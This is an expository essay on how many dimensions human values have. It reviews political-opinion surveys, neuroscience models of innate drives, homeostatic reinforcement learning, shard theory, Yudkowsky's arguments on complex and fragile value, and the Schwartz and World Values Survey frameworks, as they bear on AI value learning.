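Cycles and reversals show that one fixed score can fail, but not that people have many separate preferences. The cycle above needed only two numbers per option, and Tversky's employer follows a rule that can be stated in two sentences. Tversky also proved that when people compare options one attribute at a time and add up the advantages, their choices among options with three or more attributes are sure to be transitive only if every advantage counts in proportion to its size. Someone who gives extra weight to large differences can therefore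 produce cycles while following a compact rule that uses all the information.

Political opinion is a better test of whether people have many separate preferences, because surveys ask the same people about many unrelated issues. Researchers often summarise the answers with a left–right score. Broockman (2015), in *Approaches to Studying Policy Representation*, argues that this score measures how consistently someone takes one side but gives little information about which policies they want. A voter who holds an extreme liberal view on one issue and an extreme conservative view on another gets a middling score and looks like a moderate.

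In Broockman's surveys, people chose among seven concrete policies on each issue, ranging from very liberal to very conservative. On a typical issue, about 30% chose one of the two most liberal policies, which very few Democrats in Congress supported. Almost nobody's answers averaged that far left. A machine that learned only each person's average would predict that hardly anyone wanted such policies.

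A weak link between someone's answers on two issues could mean that they have separate views on each, or that they answered carelessly. Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan, in *Decomposing Public Opinion Variation into Ideology, Idiosyncrasy, and Instability* (2018), distinguish these possibilities with data that Broockman collected from 1,137 Americans in January 2014, 513 of whom answered again in late February. They divide the variation in opinion on each issue into three parts and average the results:

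| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Ideology: what a person's position on one left–right dimension predicts | 14% |
| Idiosyncrasy: stable views that this position does not predict | 42% |
| Instability: differences between a person's answers in the two surveys | 45% |

The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. One dimension accounts for only about a quarter of the stable variation. Adding a second dimension raises ideology's share from 14% to 24% and leaves the share for instability unchanged, but the two dimensions together still account for less than half of the stable variation. The shares also vary by issue. Views on immigration were stable but almost impossible to predict from the left–right dimension, while views on unions were mostly unstable.

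This supports the many-preferences view better than the gambling experiments do, although it only concerns how people differ. The size of the idiosyncratic share depends on which questions are asked. Opinions on marijuana looked idiosyncratic, but they might correlate closely with opinions on alcohol or gambling, which the survey didn't cover. With only two rounds of answers, Lauderdale and colleagues also cannot distinguish careless answers from real changes of mind.

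Some people's political opinions are more structured than others'. In a similar analysis of state legislators, one dimension accounted for 55% of the variation, compared with 15% for ordinary citizens on the same issues. Among citizens, it explained 23% for those who knew more about politics and 12% for those who knew less. *Idiosyncratic Issue Opinion and Political Choice*, a 2026 book based on repeated surveys in Britain, also finds that idiosyncratic opinions are widespread and affect how people vote. It finds that other opinions are organised by ideology, and that some are barely stable.

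### Options that are not on the list

A full list of pairwise preferences grows quickly with the number of options. With 1,000 options there are 499,500 pairs, and if preferences can be cyclic, a learner has to collect an answer for every one. If preferences are transitive and people answer without error, fewer than 9,000 well-chosen comparisons are enough to rank all 1,000 options. Even then, adding one more option creates 1,000 new pairs with no answers.

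Defenders of the list could reply that people treat new cases like similar old ones. Suppose a learner knows that a woman wants blunt answers from her doctor and tactful silence at a funeral, and must predict whether she wants to hear on her wedding day that her caterer is about to go bankrupt. The wedding is a solemn occasion, like the funeral, but she could act on the news, as she could at the doctor's appointment. The learner can't tell from the list which similarity matters.

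Any answer to that question brings back the structure that the list was supposed to avoid. If the similarity rule compares cases on a few features, such as whether the person can act on the information, then her preferences have a compact description after all. The general preference model has the same problem, because it can handle a new answer only if something about that answer determines its numbers. The long list remains a serious alternative only if similarity depends on a great many features, or if people's preferences about similar cases are often unrelated. The opinion surveys give some support to the second possibility, since stable views on one issue often failed to predict views on another. But they asked only one question about each issue, and a proper test would require asking the same people about many closely related cases.

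## The case for a few control signals

A list of preferences helps little with new cases unless the learner knows what makes two cases alike. In *value learning needs a low dimensional bottleneck*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 23 January 2026, the software engineer Gunnar Zarncke claims that machines can hope to learn human values "only because evolution compressed motivation" into a few narrow channels. If he is right, two cases are alike when they have the same effect on those channels, however different they look.

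### From many features to a few signals

The argument starts from the premise that evolution works through small genetic changes. If motivation depends on a few signals, a mutation can strengthen one, such as the attraction to sweet food, and change the related behaviour without disturbing the rest. Zarncke makes this point in a single clause and offers no evidence for it.

The next step is mathematical. A situation has n features that might matter to someone, motivation reduces them to k signals, with k much smaller than n, and behaviour depends only on the signals. Suppose that four features of an evening matter. One signal, comfort, adds up the food and the warmth, and another, approval, adds up the praise a person receives and the help they give:

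| Evening | Food | Warmth | Praise | Help given | Comfort | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dinner party | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Soup kitchen | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The two evenings differ on every feature but produce the same signals, so nothing that depends only on the signals can favour one over the other. The compression is lossy because nobody can work out the features from the signals.

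Zarncke suggests that the inconsistency Yampolskiy and others see as an obstacle is an expected result of lossy compression, and that the same compression leaves a learner with less to find out. He roughly estimates that it reduces the number of demonstrations needed by a factor of about 200.

Having only a few signals reduces what a learner must estimate only if it knows how features turn into signals. In the example, a learner who knows the rule has just two weights to estimate, one for comfort and one for approval. Otherwise, it still has to find out how much each of the four features counts. Zarncke recognises this problem and warns that the difficulty of mapping the bottleneck could still be fatal.

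He says he is confident in the direction of the argument but not in the numbers. He also limits his claim to architecture, arguing that evolved agents with limited resources, such as humans, pass their goals through a narrow interface. An AI system might have no such interface, because nothing in its history selected for one, and its values could then be harder to infer than ours. Even with such an interface, it might not learn values that suit humans.

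### How much a genome can hold

The size of the genome is one biological reason to expect compression. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four letters, which takes two bits to record, so the whole genome can hold at most about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. The brain has roughly 86 billion neurons and, by a common estimate, 100 trillion connections between them, called synapses. Recording which neuron a synapse leads to takes about 36 bits, so a list covering every synapse would need about 3.6 quadrillion bits, some 600,000 times what the genome can hold.

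The neuroscientist Anthony Zador calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck. His paper *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (2019) argues that the brain's wiring is far too complex for the genome to specify explicitly. *Encoding Innate Ability Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2023), from his laboratory, proposes that the genome instead contains rules for making connections. For example, the six-word rule "connect to your four nearest neighbors" specifies a grid of any size.

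This is good evidence that the genome compresses the brain's wiring, but it doesn't show that motivation has few dimensions. If specifying one drive took 10,000 bits, one per cent of the genome could hold 6,000 drives. Much of the genome also appears to have no function, which suggests that space in the genome was not scarce.

Zador himself thinks that most animal behaviour comes from the genome rather than from clever learning, and that animals learn quickly because they are born with highly structured brains. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, where he works, also reports his more speculative idea that the genome's limited capacity makes us intelligent by forcing us to adapt. The laboratory concedes that this is hard to demonstrate, since no experiment can run for billions of years, but Zador and his colleague Alexei Koulakov are exploring it with an algorithm.

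### The steering part of the brain

Zarncke's footnotes cite a different source, the model of the brain developed by Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher. In *Two subsystems* (2022), part of a series on brain-like artificial general intelligence that he revised in January 2026, Byrnes divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem is over 90% of the brain by volume and includes the cortex, the amygdala and the cerebellum. Its outputs are random early in life and become useful with experience. The Steering Subsystem, which is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains instincts that the genome specifies. It also sends the Learning Subsystem the signals that guide learning, including reward. In Byrnes's deliberately simplified example, a squirrel and a human may have similar learning algorithms, but the squirrel's brainstem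 rewards burying nuts, while the human's brainstem rewards high social status.

A better reason to expect a narrow interface comes from Byrnes's model, in which the genome can't refer directly to anything the cortex learns. A dark shape expanding overhead often means that a bird is attacking, so a mouse should run from it. The mouse's visual cortex may learn to recognise the shape, but which neurons will do so isn't fixed in advance, so the genome can't connect them to an escape response. Byrnes thinks this is why the brainstem has its own visual system, with a bird detector wired to the circuits for running away. The Steering Subsystem has no innate detector for debt or popularity, so it has to influence how people think about them through general signals such as reward. Unlike the storage limit, this reason would still hold if the genome were a thousand times larger.

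The number of signals is much less certain. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes says people probably have dozens of innate drives, while Zarncke uses ten dimensions as his example of simple values. Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* praises Byrnes's two-part picture, but its author has proposed that evolution built many highly specific cost functions, which train different parts of the cortex.

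Each drive may also need a long description. One group of neurons in the hypothalamus responds when an animal is undernourished. According to Byrnes, these neurons produce hunger, start rewarding the cortex for getting food, reduce fertility and growth, and dull pain. Zarncke notes that Byrnes talks of thousands of lines of pseudocode in the whole Steering Subsystem. The subsystem could therefore have few signals and still take a lot of detail to describe.

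Social behaviour matters most for learning human values, and here Byrnes proposes a striking compression. He attributes compassion, spite and much of status-seeking and norm-following to a single circuit. Its effects depend on whether someone sees the other person as a friend or an enemy, and on whether that other person is thinking about them. Suppose Ana is reacting to Ben:

| | Ben is not thinking about Ana | Ben is thinking about Ana |
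|---|---|---|
| **Ana sees Ben as a friend** | Sympathy Reward: she likes to see him happy | Approval Reward: she likes him to admire her |
| **Ana sees Ben as an enemy** | Schadenfreude Reward: she likes to see him suffer | Provocation Reward: she likes to pick fights with him |

If Byrnes is right, two yes-or-no distinctions organise much of moral life, but the circuit is still a hypothesis. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, he argues that rodent studies have clearly shown that groups of hypothalamic neurons control innate social reactions, but he only expects that similar circuits underlie the human drive to feel liked or admired.

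Byrnes also accepts that there could just as well have been two, three or seven circuits for these behaviours, and he assigns play, loneliness, love and lust to other circuits. Explanations of difficult cases tend to add drives. He answers a question about sociopaths under *6 reasons why alignment-is-hard discourse seems alien to human intuitions* by tracing the pursuit of prestige mainly to Approval Reward and the pursuit of dominance to a separate drive, because some sociopaths may have little of one and plenty of the other. A commenter on *Social drives 2* doubts that Approval Reward could make people start punishing harmless offences such as bad fashion, although it could keep the habit going. The commenter wonders whether a third motivation is involved.

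Drives are different from the desires that people can name. Byrnes treats a desire as a learned concept that was active just before a reward and now seems good in itself, so both world peace and a nap can be desires. A thought alone can trigger reward, as when someone realises an hour later that a confusing remark was a compliment. The signals therefore depend partly on what a person has learned. *Computational anatomy of human values* maintains that the resulting values may be far more complicated than the signals.

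### Hunger, thirst and a changing ranking

Researchers have worked out the mathematics of control signals most fully for bodily needs. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, describe an animal's internal state by variables such as blood glucose and body temperature. Each variable has a set point, which is its ideal level. The drive, D, is the animal's distance from its set points, and the reward from an outcome is the amount by which D falls:

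D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

reward = D before − D after

where each h is the current level of a variable and h* its set point. The exponents n and m are adjustable, and setting both to 2 gives ordinary straight-line distance.

Suppose an animal is 3 units short of food and 4 units short of water. Its drive, D, is √(9 + 16) = 5. Food that removes 3 units of hunger leaves only the thirst, so D falls to 4 and the reward is 1. Water that removes 3 units of thirst leaves hunger at 3 and thirst at 1. D then falls to √10, or about 3.16, and the reward is about 1.84, so the animal should drink first.

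After the drink, the same food reduces D from 3.16 to 1, which gives a reward of about 2.16. Drinking just enough to remove the last unit of thirst reduces D only to 3, for a reward of about 0.16. Drinking another 3 units instead would take the animal past its set point and give a reward of −0.44.

| State | Reward for food | Reward for water |
|---|---|---|
| Hunger 3, thirst 4 | 1.00 | 1.84 |
| Hunger 3, thirst 1 | 2.16 | 0.16 |

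The ranking of food and water has flipped, although the set points and the rule for computing reward have not changed. An observer who recorded only the choices would see water chosen over food once and food chosen over water once, and a Bradley–Terry model fitted to those two choices would give food and water equal scores.

Knowing D wouldn't be enough to predict the choices either. An animal with hunger 4 and thirst 3 also has a drive of 5, but it would get 1.84 from the food and 1 from the water. The learner has to know the level of each need. That makes two dimensions here, and in a real animal one for each variable its body regulates. The theory works for any number of dimensions, so it doesn't support the claim that there are only a few.

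It does show how one reward signal can serve many needs at once. Keramati and Gutkin prove that if an animal gives less weight to later rewards, the behaviour that maximises its total reward also minimises its total distance from its set points, with later distances discounted in the same way. In the example, eating and drinking earn 4 in total in either order. If the second reward counts for 90% of its size, drinking first is worth about 3.78 and eating first 3.70, so the animal meets its more pressing need first. Without discounting, it would have no reason to prefer a short route to its set points over one that nearly killed it.

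Several findings fit the theory. Rats work harder for larger amounts of food, and also when they are hungrier. One need can also reduce the value of meeting another. The food in the example would be worth 3 to an animal that wasn't thirsty, but only 1 to an animal with a thirst of 4. Similarly, experiments show that hunger inhibits sexual behaviour. There is also a physical route by which the body's needs could affect learning, because hormones that reflect its reserves act on the dopamine neurons thought to carry the learning signal. Ghrelin, which signals hunger, excites these neurons, while leptin and insulin inhibit them.

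Keramati and Gutkin chose exponents that make their formula match the behavioural findings, so the match is weaker evidence than a successful new prediction would be. They also make a new prediction about animals that receive some of their water by mouth and the rest through a tube into the stomach. The larger the share by mouth, the sooner the animals should be sated.

### Whether compression explains inconsistency

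Anyone who knew the animal's levels of hunger and thirst could predict its choices perfectly, so the change from water to food is not an example of lossy compression. The choices look inconsistent only to an observer who can't see the animal's internal state.

Compression alone would make preferences consistent. As long as the weights stay fixed, every option has one score, so preferences can't be circular or change from day to day. Compression can give two options the same score, though. In the example of the two evenings, someone who weights comfort at 2 and approval at 1 scores both evenings at 2 × 3 + 1 × 3 = 9. A person who breaks ties at random may look inconsistent, but only when the scores are equal or nearly so.

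Lossy signals can cause conflicts when they leave out something that matters. Keramati and Gutkin propose that the brain estimates how much food or water will help from its taste and smell, without waiting for digestion. They cite a 1969 experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a green key for water. The green key then stopped working, and a new yellow key delivered water either by mouth or straight into the stomach. The animals that could taste the water soon switched to the yellow key, but the others showed no interest in it. Yet in related experiments, when animals stopped drinking depended only on the total amount of water, whichever way it arrived. Keramati and Gutkin similarly explain that saccharin is appealing, despite having no calories, because its taste leads the brain to overestimate how much it will reduce hunger.

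Zarncke's claim fits cases like this fairly well. Someone may know that a sweetener has no calories and crave it anyway, because the signal responds to sweetness regardless of what they know. The claim is less convincing for the gambling experiments. Lichtenstein and Slovic traced their students' reversals to a shortcut in setting prices, and nothing in the experiments connects that shortcut to a compressed motive.

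### What could count against the view

The argument rests partly on evidence that the genome can't list the brain's connections and that signals from the hypothalamus affect what animals learn about food and drink. But it is conjecture that humans have only a few such signals, that these govern morality as well as eating and drinking, and that compression is why people contradict themselves.

Inconsistency does little to support those conjectures. Contradictory choices would be evidence for a few control signals only if consistent choices were evidence against them, yet someone with few signals, fixed weights and steady needs would choose consistently. Rival views also predict contradictions, since people with thousands of unrelated preferences would contradict themselves whenever they formed a preference on the spot, and so would people whose attention wandered.

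Experiments could disprove more specific versions of the view. In Keramati and Gutkin's model, a hungry animal never prefers a small meal to a larger one, however thirsty it is, unless the larger meal would take it past its set point. Its preferences also can't form a cycle while its needs stay the same. An experimenter can check both predictions by controlling how long the animal goes without food and water. Researchers can measure physiological stability independently of what the animal seeks, which Keramati and Gutkin consider an advantage over theories that define reward as whatever animals seek and then say that animals seek reward.

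Nobody has a comparable measure of the need for approval. If a man seeks praise on Monday and avoids it on Tuesday, a defender of the view can say that his need for approval fell overnight, or that another drive outweighed it. Hayden and Niv's objection to utilities that change with circumstances applies here too, because a hidden state that can vary freely will fit any record of choices. The view is testable only if its defenders specify the signals, and what raises or lowers them, before anyone looks at the choices.

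Zarncke proposes a test that doesn't rely on inconsistency. If about ten dimensions underlie people's values, predictions of their choices should improve quickly at first and then level off after roughly 150 comparisons. Steady improvement over thousands of comparisons would count against his hypothesis. If predictions did level off, the result would be harder to interpret, because the same thing would happen if the questions covered only a narrow range of subjects or if the remaining errors came from careless answers.

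Even a clear result in Zarncke's favour wouldn't show that evolution was responsible. As a commenter on the post points out, any effective learning algorithm needs a strong bias towards simple solutions, so people might acquire fairly simple values without a genetic bottleneck.

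## The case that learned values outgrow the signals behind them

Learning can also make values more complicated. A child whose strongest reward is other people's approval may grow up to care about honesty, cricket and the proper way to bury the dead, none of which the reward specifies. If values form this way, a complete list of the control signals people are born with might not be enough for a machine to work out what adults care about.

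### One criterion, many desires

A well-known argument that human values are complex starts with evolution. Natural selection has a single criterion, the number of copies of a gene that reach later generations. In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky asks why natural selection didn't produce people who care only about passing on their genes.

His answer is that most animals can't plan far enough ahead. An animal that wanted only to reproduce would have to work out that eating fat in autumn helps it survive the winter and breed in spring. Animals instead evolved to find immediate reward in things that tended to correlate with reproduction, such as sweet food, sex, building nests and helping siblings. When humans became able to reason about distant consequences, they used the ability to get more of what they already found rewarding, for example by inventing contraception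 and chocolate.

Yudkowsky calls the result "a thousand shards of desire". He therefore expects many innate rewards, whereas Zarncke expects few. The essay explains why people don't all want one thing, but it doesn't count the rewards or show how much learning adds to them.

In *Complexity of value*, Yudkowsky considers an AI system that programmers have to finish before they switch it on, and that can't learn anything more from people afterwards. He claims that its goals would have to contain a large amount of information for it to act acceptably. The claim is about description length, and it doesn't cover a system that keeps learning from people. The instructions for such a system might be short even if a description of what it has to learn would be long.

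### What losing one component would do

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argues that human values are fragile as well as complex, so that a future shaped by almost all of them, with one left out, could be worth almost nothing. A mind without boredom might replay its single best experience forever. A mind that wanted the feeling of discovery, but didn't care whether it had discovered anything, might settle for the feeling. A mind that didn't value conscious experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, although Yudkowsky isn't sure such a mind is possible. He says more than one omission would do this much damage, but he doesn't say every omission would.

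He also doesn't expect a machine to develop boredom by itself. He thinks most possible utility maximisers would explore only while exploring was useful, then repeat the best option they had found.

How much an omission costs depends on how the components combine. Suppose a machine divides 100 units of effort between discovery (d) and variety (v), and people value both equally. If the machine ignores variety, it puts all 100 units into discovery:

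| True value of the outcome | Even split | All discovery | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| √(d × v) | 50 | 0 | 100% |
| √d + √v | 14.1 | 10 | 29% |

In the first row, discovery is worthless without variety, while in the second, each is worth something alone. Yudkowsky's examples are convincing only if other values are worthless without boredom or consciousness, as in the first row. Whether they are is a judgement about what makes a life good.

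*On the fragility of values* argues that values are fragile while someone is defining them but fairly robust afterwards. Suppose a machine maximises U + W, where U is the complete human utility function and W is an irrelevant term that always lies between 0 and 1. Adding W can lower U by at most one unit, which does little harm if one unit is small. If someone leaves out part of U, however, the machine has no reason to supply the missing part.

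It may supply some anyway. A reply to the post points out that the modern world produces a lot of carbon dioxide without trying to maximise it. The reply also suggests that people want some things, such as autonomy, only as a means to others. If so, leaving them off a list of ultimate goals would do no damage.

The worrying omissions for a value learner are the values its data can't reveal. For example, a factor analysis of survey answers would miss a hatred of monotony if everyone shared it.

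### How rewards could train many values

In 2022, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory, which tries to explain how crude innate rewards produce adult values. *shard theory is it true for humans* describes their example of a baby who likes juice. When the baby grabs a pouch and gets a sweet drink, the reward strengthens the thoughts and movements that led to it, a process called credit assignment, so the baby grabs more readily the next time a pouch is within reach. Further rewards strengthen crawling towards a pouch and, eventually, working out where one might be.

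The child now has a shard, a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in particular situations. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, gives a social example. Seeing a friend smile is rewarding, so it strengthens the thoughts that came before it, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. One kind of reward can train many shards, because what each shard responds to depends on what the person was doing and thinking when the reward came.

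Shards could also explain some inconsistent choices. Suppose a girl's juice shard adds 2 to the appeal of the kitchen when she can see a pouch and nothing when she can't, while her friendship shard always adds 1 to the appeal of the garden. She'll go to the kitchen on days when she sees a pouch and to the garden on other days, even if she is equally thirsty every day. Filan (2023) introduces an interview with Pope by asking whether superhuman AI will be a coherent utility maximiser or "a mishmash of contextually activated desires", which is roughly how shard theory describes people.

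Critics reply that the theory attributes too much to experience, since twin studies find that genes account for part of the variation in people's biases. But genes could produce such differences between people by making some rewards stronger than others. The theory's vagueness is a more serious problem. Early readers asked how many neurons make up a shard and whether neurons move from one shard to another, and nobody can count a person's shards without a definition that answers such questions.

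Beren Millidge, who draws on neuroscience and machine learning, gives language a larger role. In his account, the cortex learns mainly by predicting what it will see and hear next. People often judge one another's conduct, so a child needs concepts such as fairness to predict what people will say. The child can learn these concepts before caring about them. Rewards such as praise then attach good or bad feelings to the concepts. The cortex also sends signals back to the reward system, so being fair can become rewarding even when nobody praises it.

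The feelings spread to related concepts. Suppose a man's brain gives each concept two coordinates, and his feeling about a concept equals its first coordinate. Thrift is at (1, 0), so he likes it, and mending clothes is at (0.2, 0.9), so he hardly cares about it. After he has heard people mention the two together for years, mending might move to (0.8, 0.5). His feeling about it would then rise from 0.2 to 0.8, even though his rewards haven't changed and he may never have mended anything.

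Millidge thinks propaganda works this way, and that it explains why people's views on logically unrelated political issues are correlated. The opinion surveys suggest this happens less than he implies, since most of the stable views ordinary Americans held didn't follow the left–right pattern.

Millidge expects learned concepts to matter most when people have enough food and shelter, because bodily rewards then give them little guidance and they fall back on their culture's ideas of what they should do. He presents all this as speculation and expects many of the details to be wrong. He also thinks that values are highly compressible, even though nobody could specify them perfectly, and that a machine could learn them largely as people do, from language about values.

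### Whether a short reward function means short values

Both accounts support a commenter's objection to Zarncke's argument. The commenter argued that a reward function's description length doesn't limit that of the values it trains, because the learner also absorbs information from experience.

Suppose a girl's only reward is 1 when people approve of what she does and 0 when they don't. Her village has 1,000 customs, such as taking off shoes indoors, and each could just as easily have been the opposite. One sentence describes the reward, but recording the customs she learns takes 1,000 bits. A child with the same reward in another such village would learn the opposite of 500 of these customs on average.

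More generally, anyone who knew the reward, the learning procedure and everything the learner had experienced could reconstruct the learned values. Apart from a small constant, this gives

length(values) ≤ length(reward) + length(learning procedure) + length(experience)

The experience term can be enormous, so a short reward function guarantees very little about the values.

Zarncke replies that the description length of each dimension can be high, though "not arbitrarily high", and cites Byrnes's figure of thousands of lines of pseudocode for the steering system. But that figure limits only the innate part, and the objection is about what experience adds.

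The brain's storage limits how complex human values can be. The commenter who raised the objection doesn't think human values are particularly simple, but accepts that they can't fill all the brain's spare capacity. Another commenter points out that some language models fit into 8 gigabytes, including a decent approximation of goodness and everything else they encode. Eight gigabytes is still more than ten times what the human genome can hold, so this limit allows values to need a much longer description than any the genome could hold of the rewards.

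The objection shows only that learned values can require a long description. If most of the village's customs followed from a rule about keeping the house clean, the girl could learn the rule and forget the individual cases. A learner biased towards simple solutions would favour such rules wherever they exist.

It's also unclear whether the 1,000 customs are values. If the girl follows them only to win approval, she has one value and 1,000 beliefs about how to satisfy it, and she would drop a custom once her neighbours stopped caring. If she would still take off her shoes when living alone, she has come to value the custom for itself. Shard theory and Millidge's account both suggest this happens, but neither measures how often.

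Part of Zarncke's argument still holds. If the innate signals are few, a machine that knew them might need to see fewer of a person's choices, but only if it also had a good record of what that person had experienced. The commenter who raised the objection concedes that a machine with unlimited computing power could recover human values from a few bits, because simple physical laws ultimately produced both the rewards and the experience, but no real machine could do the calculation.

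### Values that follow from other values

If many apparent values are really means to an end, a machine could predict them without seeing any choices that reveal them. De Font-Reaulx (2025) bases a method of value learning on this idea in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*. For example, he doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, though he has never made a choice that shows it. He is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, doesn't want one either, because it would threaten the cousin's health.

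Statistical predictions can fill some of the gaps. Spotify, for example, can predict whether someone will like an unfamiliar band from what that person and others have listened to. De Font-Reaulx doubts that this will work for choices that depend on personal circumstances, or for new technologies and catastrophes that have no precedent. He proposes calculating the value of an outcome o from its effects on other outcomes:

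V(o) = r(o) + Impact(o, x₁) + … + Impact(o, xₙ)

Here r(o) is the value of o for its own sake, and the x's are outcomes it might affect. The impact on each x is the difference that o makes to its expected value:

Impact(o, x) = [V(x)P(x | o) + V(not x)P(not x | o)] − [V(x)P(x | not o) + V(not x)P(not x | not o)]

The probabilities are the person's own beliefs about what would happen with and without o.

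His example is Miriam, who gets a flu vaccine. Suppose that flu is worth −100 to her and avoiding it 0, and that she thinks the vaccine cuts her risk from 15% to 5%. The impact is −5 − (−15) = 10. If the injection itself is worth −2 because it hurts, being vaccinated is worth 8 to her. If she believed she was already immune, the impact would be 0 and the total −2, so she would skip it. An inverse reinforcement learning system might infer that Miriam finds vaccination rewarding in itself, and wrongly predict that she would want it even if she were immune.

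The inference also works in reverse. Miriam getting the vaccine is evidence that she wants to avoid flu, which helps predict whether she'll wash her hands or stay away from a sick friend. An ordinary utility function can't support this inference because it records how much she values each outcome but not why.

De Font-Reaulx concludes that human values are not irreducibly complex. His examples show that many values can be predicted from others, but the formula works for any number of things that people value for their own sake. He lists burgers, freedom of speech and Liverpool scoring among the things people value, and it's hard to see which more basic value a machine could use to predict that someone wants Liverpool to score. He offers no experiment, and the neuroscience he cites as overwhelming support depends on the common currency that Hayden and Niv dispute.

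The method also needs a model of what each person believes, which could take longer to describe than their basic values. A machine can learn from other sources that vaccines prevent flu, but it still has to find out whether Miriam thinks so. False beliefs also raise a normative question. De Font-Reaulx asks whether an AI system should help someone to smoke if they want to only because they think smoking is harmless.

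### Thick values and shared meanings

Adding up impacts assumes that a person can put all their values on one scale. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that people always can, and suggest modelling decisions in three stages, which they call Evaluate, Commensurate, Decide. Suppose someone must choose between a democracy where they risk severe poverty and a country that offers material security but no political freedom. They first judge each country by its freedom and by its security. They then try to weigh the two judgements against each other, and may find that neither country is better overall but that the two aren't equally good. Finally they decide, even if they couldn't rank the countries.

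This choice involves only two values, but each may need a long description. Judging whether an action is universalisable, for example, requires simulating what would happen if everyone did it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore object to treating values simply as features for a learner to weight. They concede that reward and utility functions are useful partly because they are compact, and they want any replacement to be compact too. They suggest that language models, which seem to have learned roughly how people use evaluative words, could supply the concepts for a more structured model of human decisions.

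*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* ties thick values less to the individual, arguing that values get their meaning from particular social situations. It compares them to emotions, on the view that "anger" names a varied collection of episodes with no common core. If honesty is like that, two societies that both prize it could disagree about most particular cases, and a score for how much someone values honesty would predict little about what they do.

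The paper's own evidence comes from a review of 94 papers on value alignment, and it concerns the assumptions that researchers make. The review found that 79% of the papers never defined or described values, while 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them. It classified 66% as treating values thinly and 3% as treating them thickly, but pairs of readers agreed on that classification only 52.8% of the time. The figures for definitions and preferences are more reliable, with agreement of about 75% and 86%. They show that the field has mostly neglected thick values, but studies of people are needed to determine whether their values really vary this much between situations.

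## How many dimensions surveys of values and morals find

Researchers have asked hundreds of thousands of people what they value, what they consider wrong and how they would share or gamble with money. The answers appear to have between two and nineteen dimensions, depending on the survey and the method. Each dimension is a way in which people or countries differ.

### Ten values in a circle, or nineteen

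The most widely used model of personal values grew out of a list of 36 that the social psychologist Milton Rokeach drew up in the 1970s. *Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values survey* describes how Shalom Schwartz and Wolfgang Bilsky mapped people's answers, placing values closer together the more strongly they correlated. The values formed a rough circle. In 1992 Schwartz published a fuller theory, tested in 20 countries, with ten values in this order around the circle: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security, which is next to power. Benevolence here means care for people one knows, and universalism means care for everyone and for nature.

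Neighbouring values have compatible motives, while opposite values conflict. Someone who seeks novelty, for example, often has to break with custom. Two axes summarise the conflicts. One runs from openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) to conservation (security, conformity and tradition). The other runs from self-enhancement (power and achievement) to self-transcendence (universalism and benevolence).

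A circle of values can be described in two dimensions, however many values it is divided into. Suppose the correlation between two values equals the cosine of the angle between them. Ten evenly spaced values are 36 degrees apart, so neighbours correlate at 0.81 and opposites at −1. Two coordinates per value reproduce every correlation, and would still do so if we divided the circle into 50 values. Schwartz wrote in 1992 that his "partitioning of the space is arbitrary".

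Twenty years later, Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012) divided the values more finely in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*. They split security into personal and societal security, for instance, and ended up with 19 values. They wrote three questions for each value and put the 57 questions to 6,059 people, mostly students, in 15 samples from 10 countries. They then tested a model with 19 correlated factors, plus one common factor to absorb any general tendency to give high ratings.

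The comparative fit index measures how much better a model fits the answers than one that assumes the questions are unrelated. A perfect fit scores 1, and the team wanted at least 0.90. The model scored 0.869 among people who answered on a six-point scale and 0.843 among those who used an eleven-point scale. After the team dropped nine questions and moved another to a different value, the scores rose to 0.915 and 0.892. A model that grouped the 19 values back into the original ten scored only 0.886 and 0.860, although two other measures of fit were acceptable. The improved scores somewhat overstate the fit because the team used the same data to choose which questions to drop.

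The 19 values seem to be more than arbitrary slices of a two-dimensional circle. If two dimensions accounted for all their correlations, at least two of the values would lie within 19 degrees of each other and correlate at about 0.95 or more. Schwartz and colleagues found no correlation above 0.80 between any two values. The two axes describe the pattern of conflicts well, but someone's position on them doesn't determine how much they care about each value.

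The circle has appeared in many places. Schwartz and colleagues drew on maps from 344 samples in 83 countries, and *Value-related educational goals of primary school teachers* found it again in representative samples from Switzerland and the UK. But Bilsky, Janik and Schwartz concluded in 2011 that it fits somewhat less well in less developed societies.

### Two axes for countries

The World Values Survey, which has questioned people around the world since 1981, is the source of an even shorter list. In *Modernization, Cultural Change and Democracy* (2005), the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel analyse ten of its questions, five for each of two axes:

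- **Traditional or secular-rational values.** Traditional answers say that God is very important, that children should learn obedience and faith rather than independence and determination, that abortion is never justifiable, that the respondent is proud of their nation, and that people should respect authority more.
- **Survival or self-expression values.** Survival answers put economic and physical security before self-expression, report not being very happy, call homosexuality never justifiable, reject signing petitions and say that one must be very careful about trusting people.

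Inglehart and Welzel first analyzed country averages of the answers to more than 200 surveys from 78 societies. They then repeated the analysis on the individual answers of 165,594 people in 65 societies.

| Variation explained | Traditional/secular-rational | Survival/self-expression | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between countries | 46% | 25% | 71% |
| Between individuals | 26% | 13% | 39% |

If the ten questions were completely unrelated, any two of them would account for 20% of the variation, so 39% is a real but modest pattern. The individual-level analysis also pools people from all 65 societies, so some of the 39% still comes from differences between countries.

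In *Exploring the Unknown* (2005), Inglehart and Welzel predict a country's position on the axes from its income, its mix of jobs, its years under communism and its cultural heritage. Their predictions for 64 countries surveyed around 2000, including 12 that were new to the survey, were close to the observed positions on average. They also published predictions for about 120 countries before the next round of surveys.

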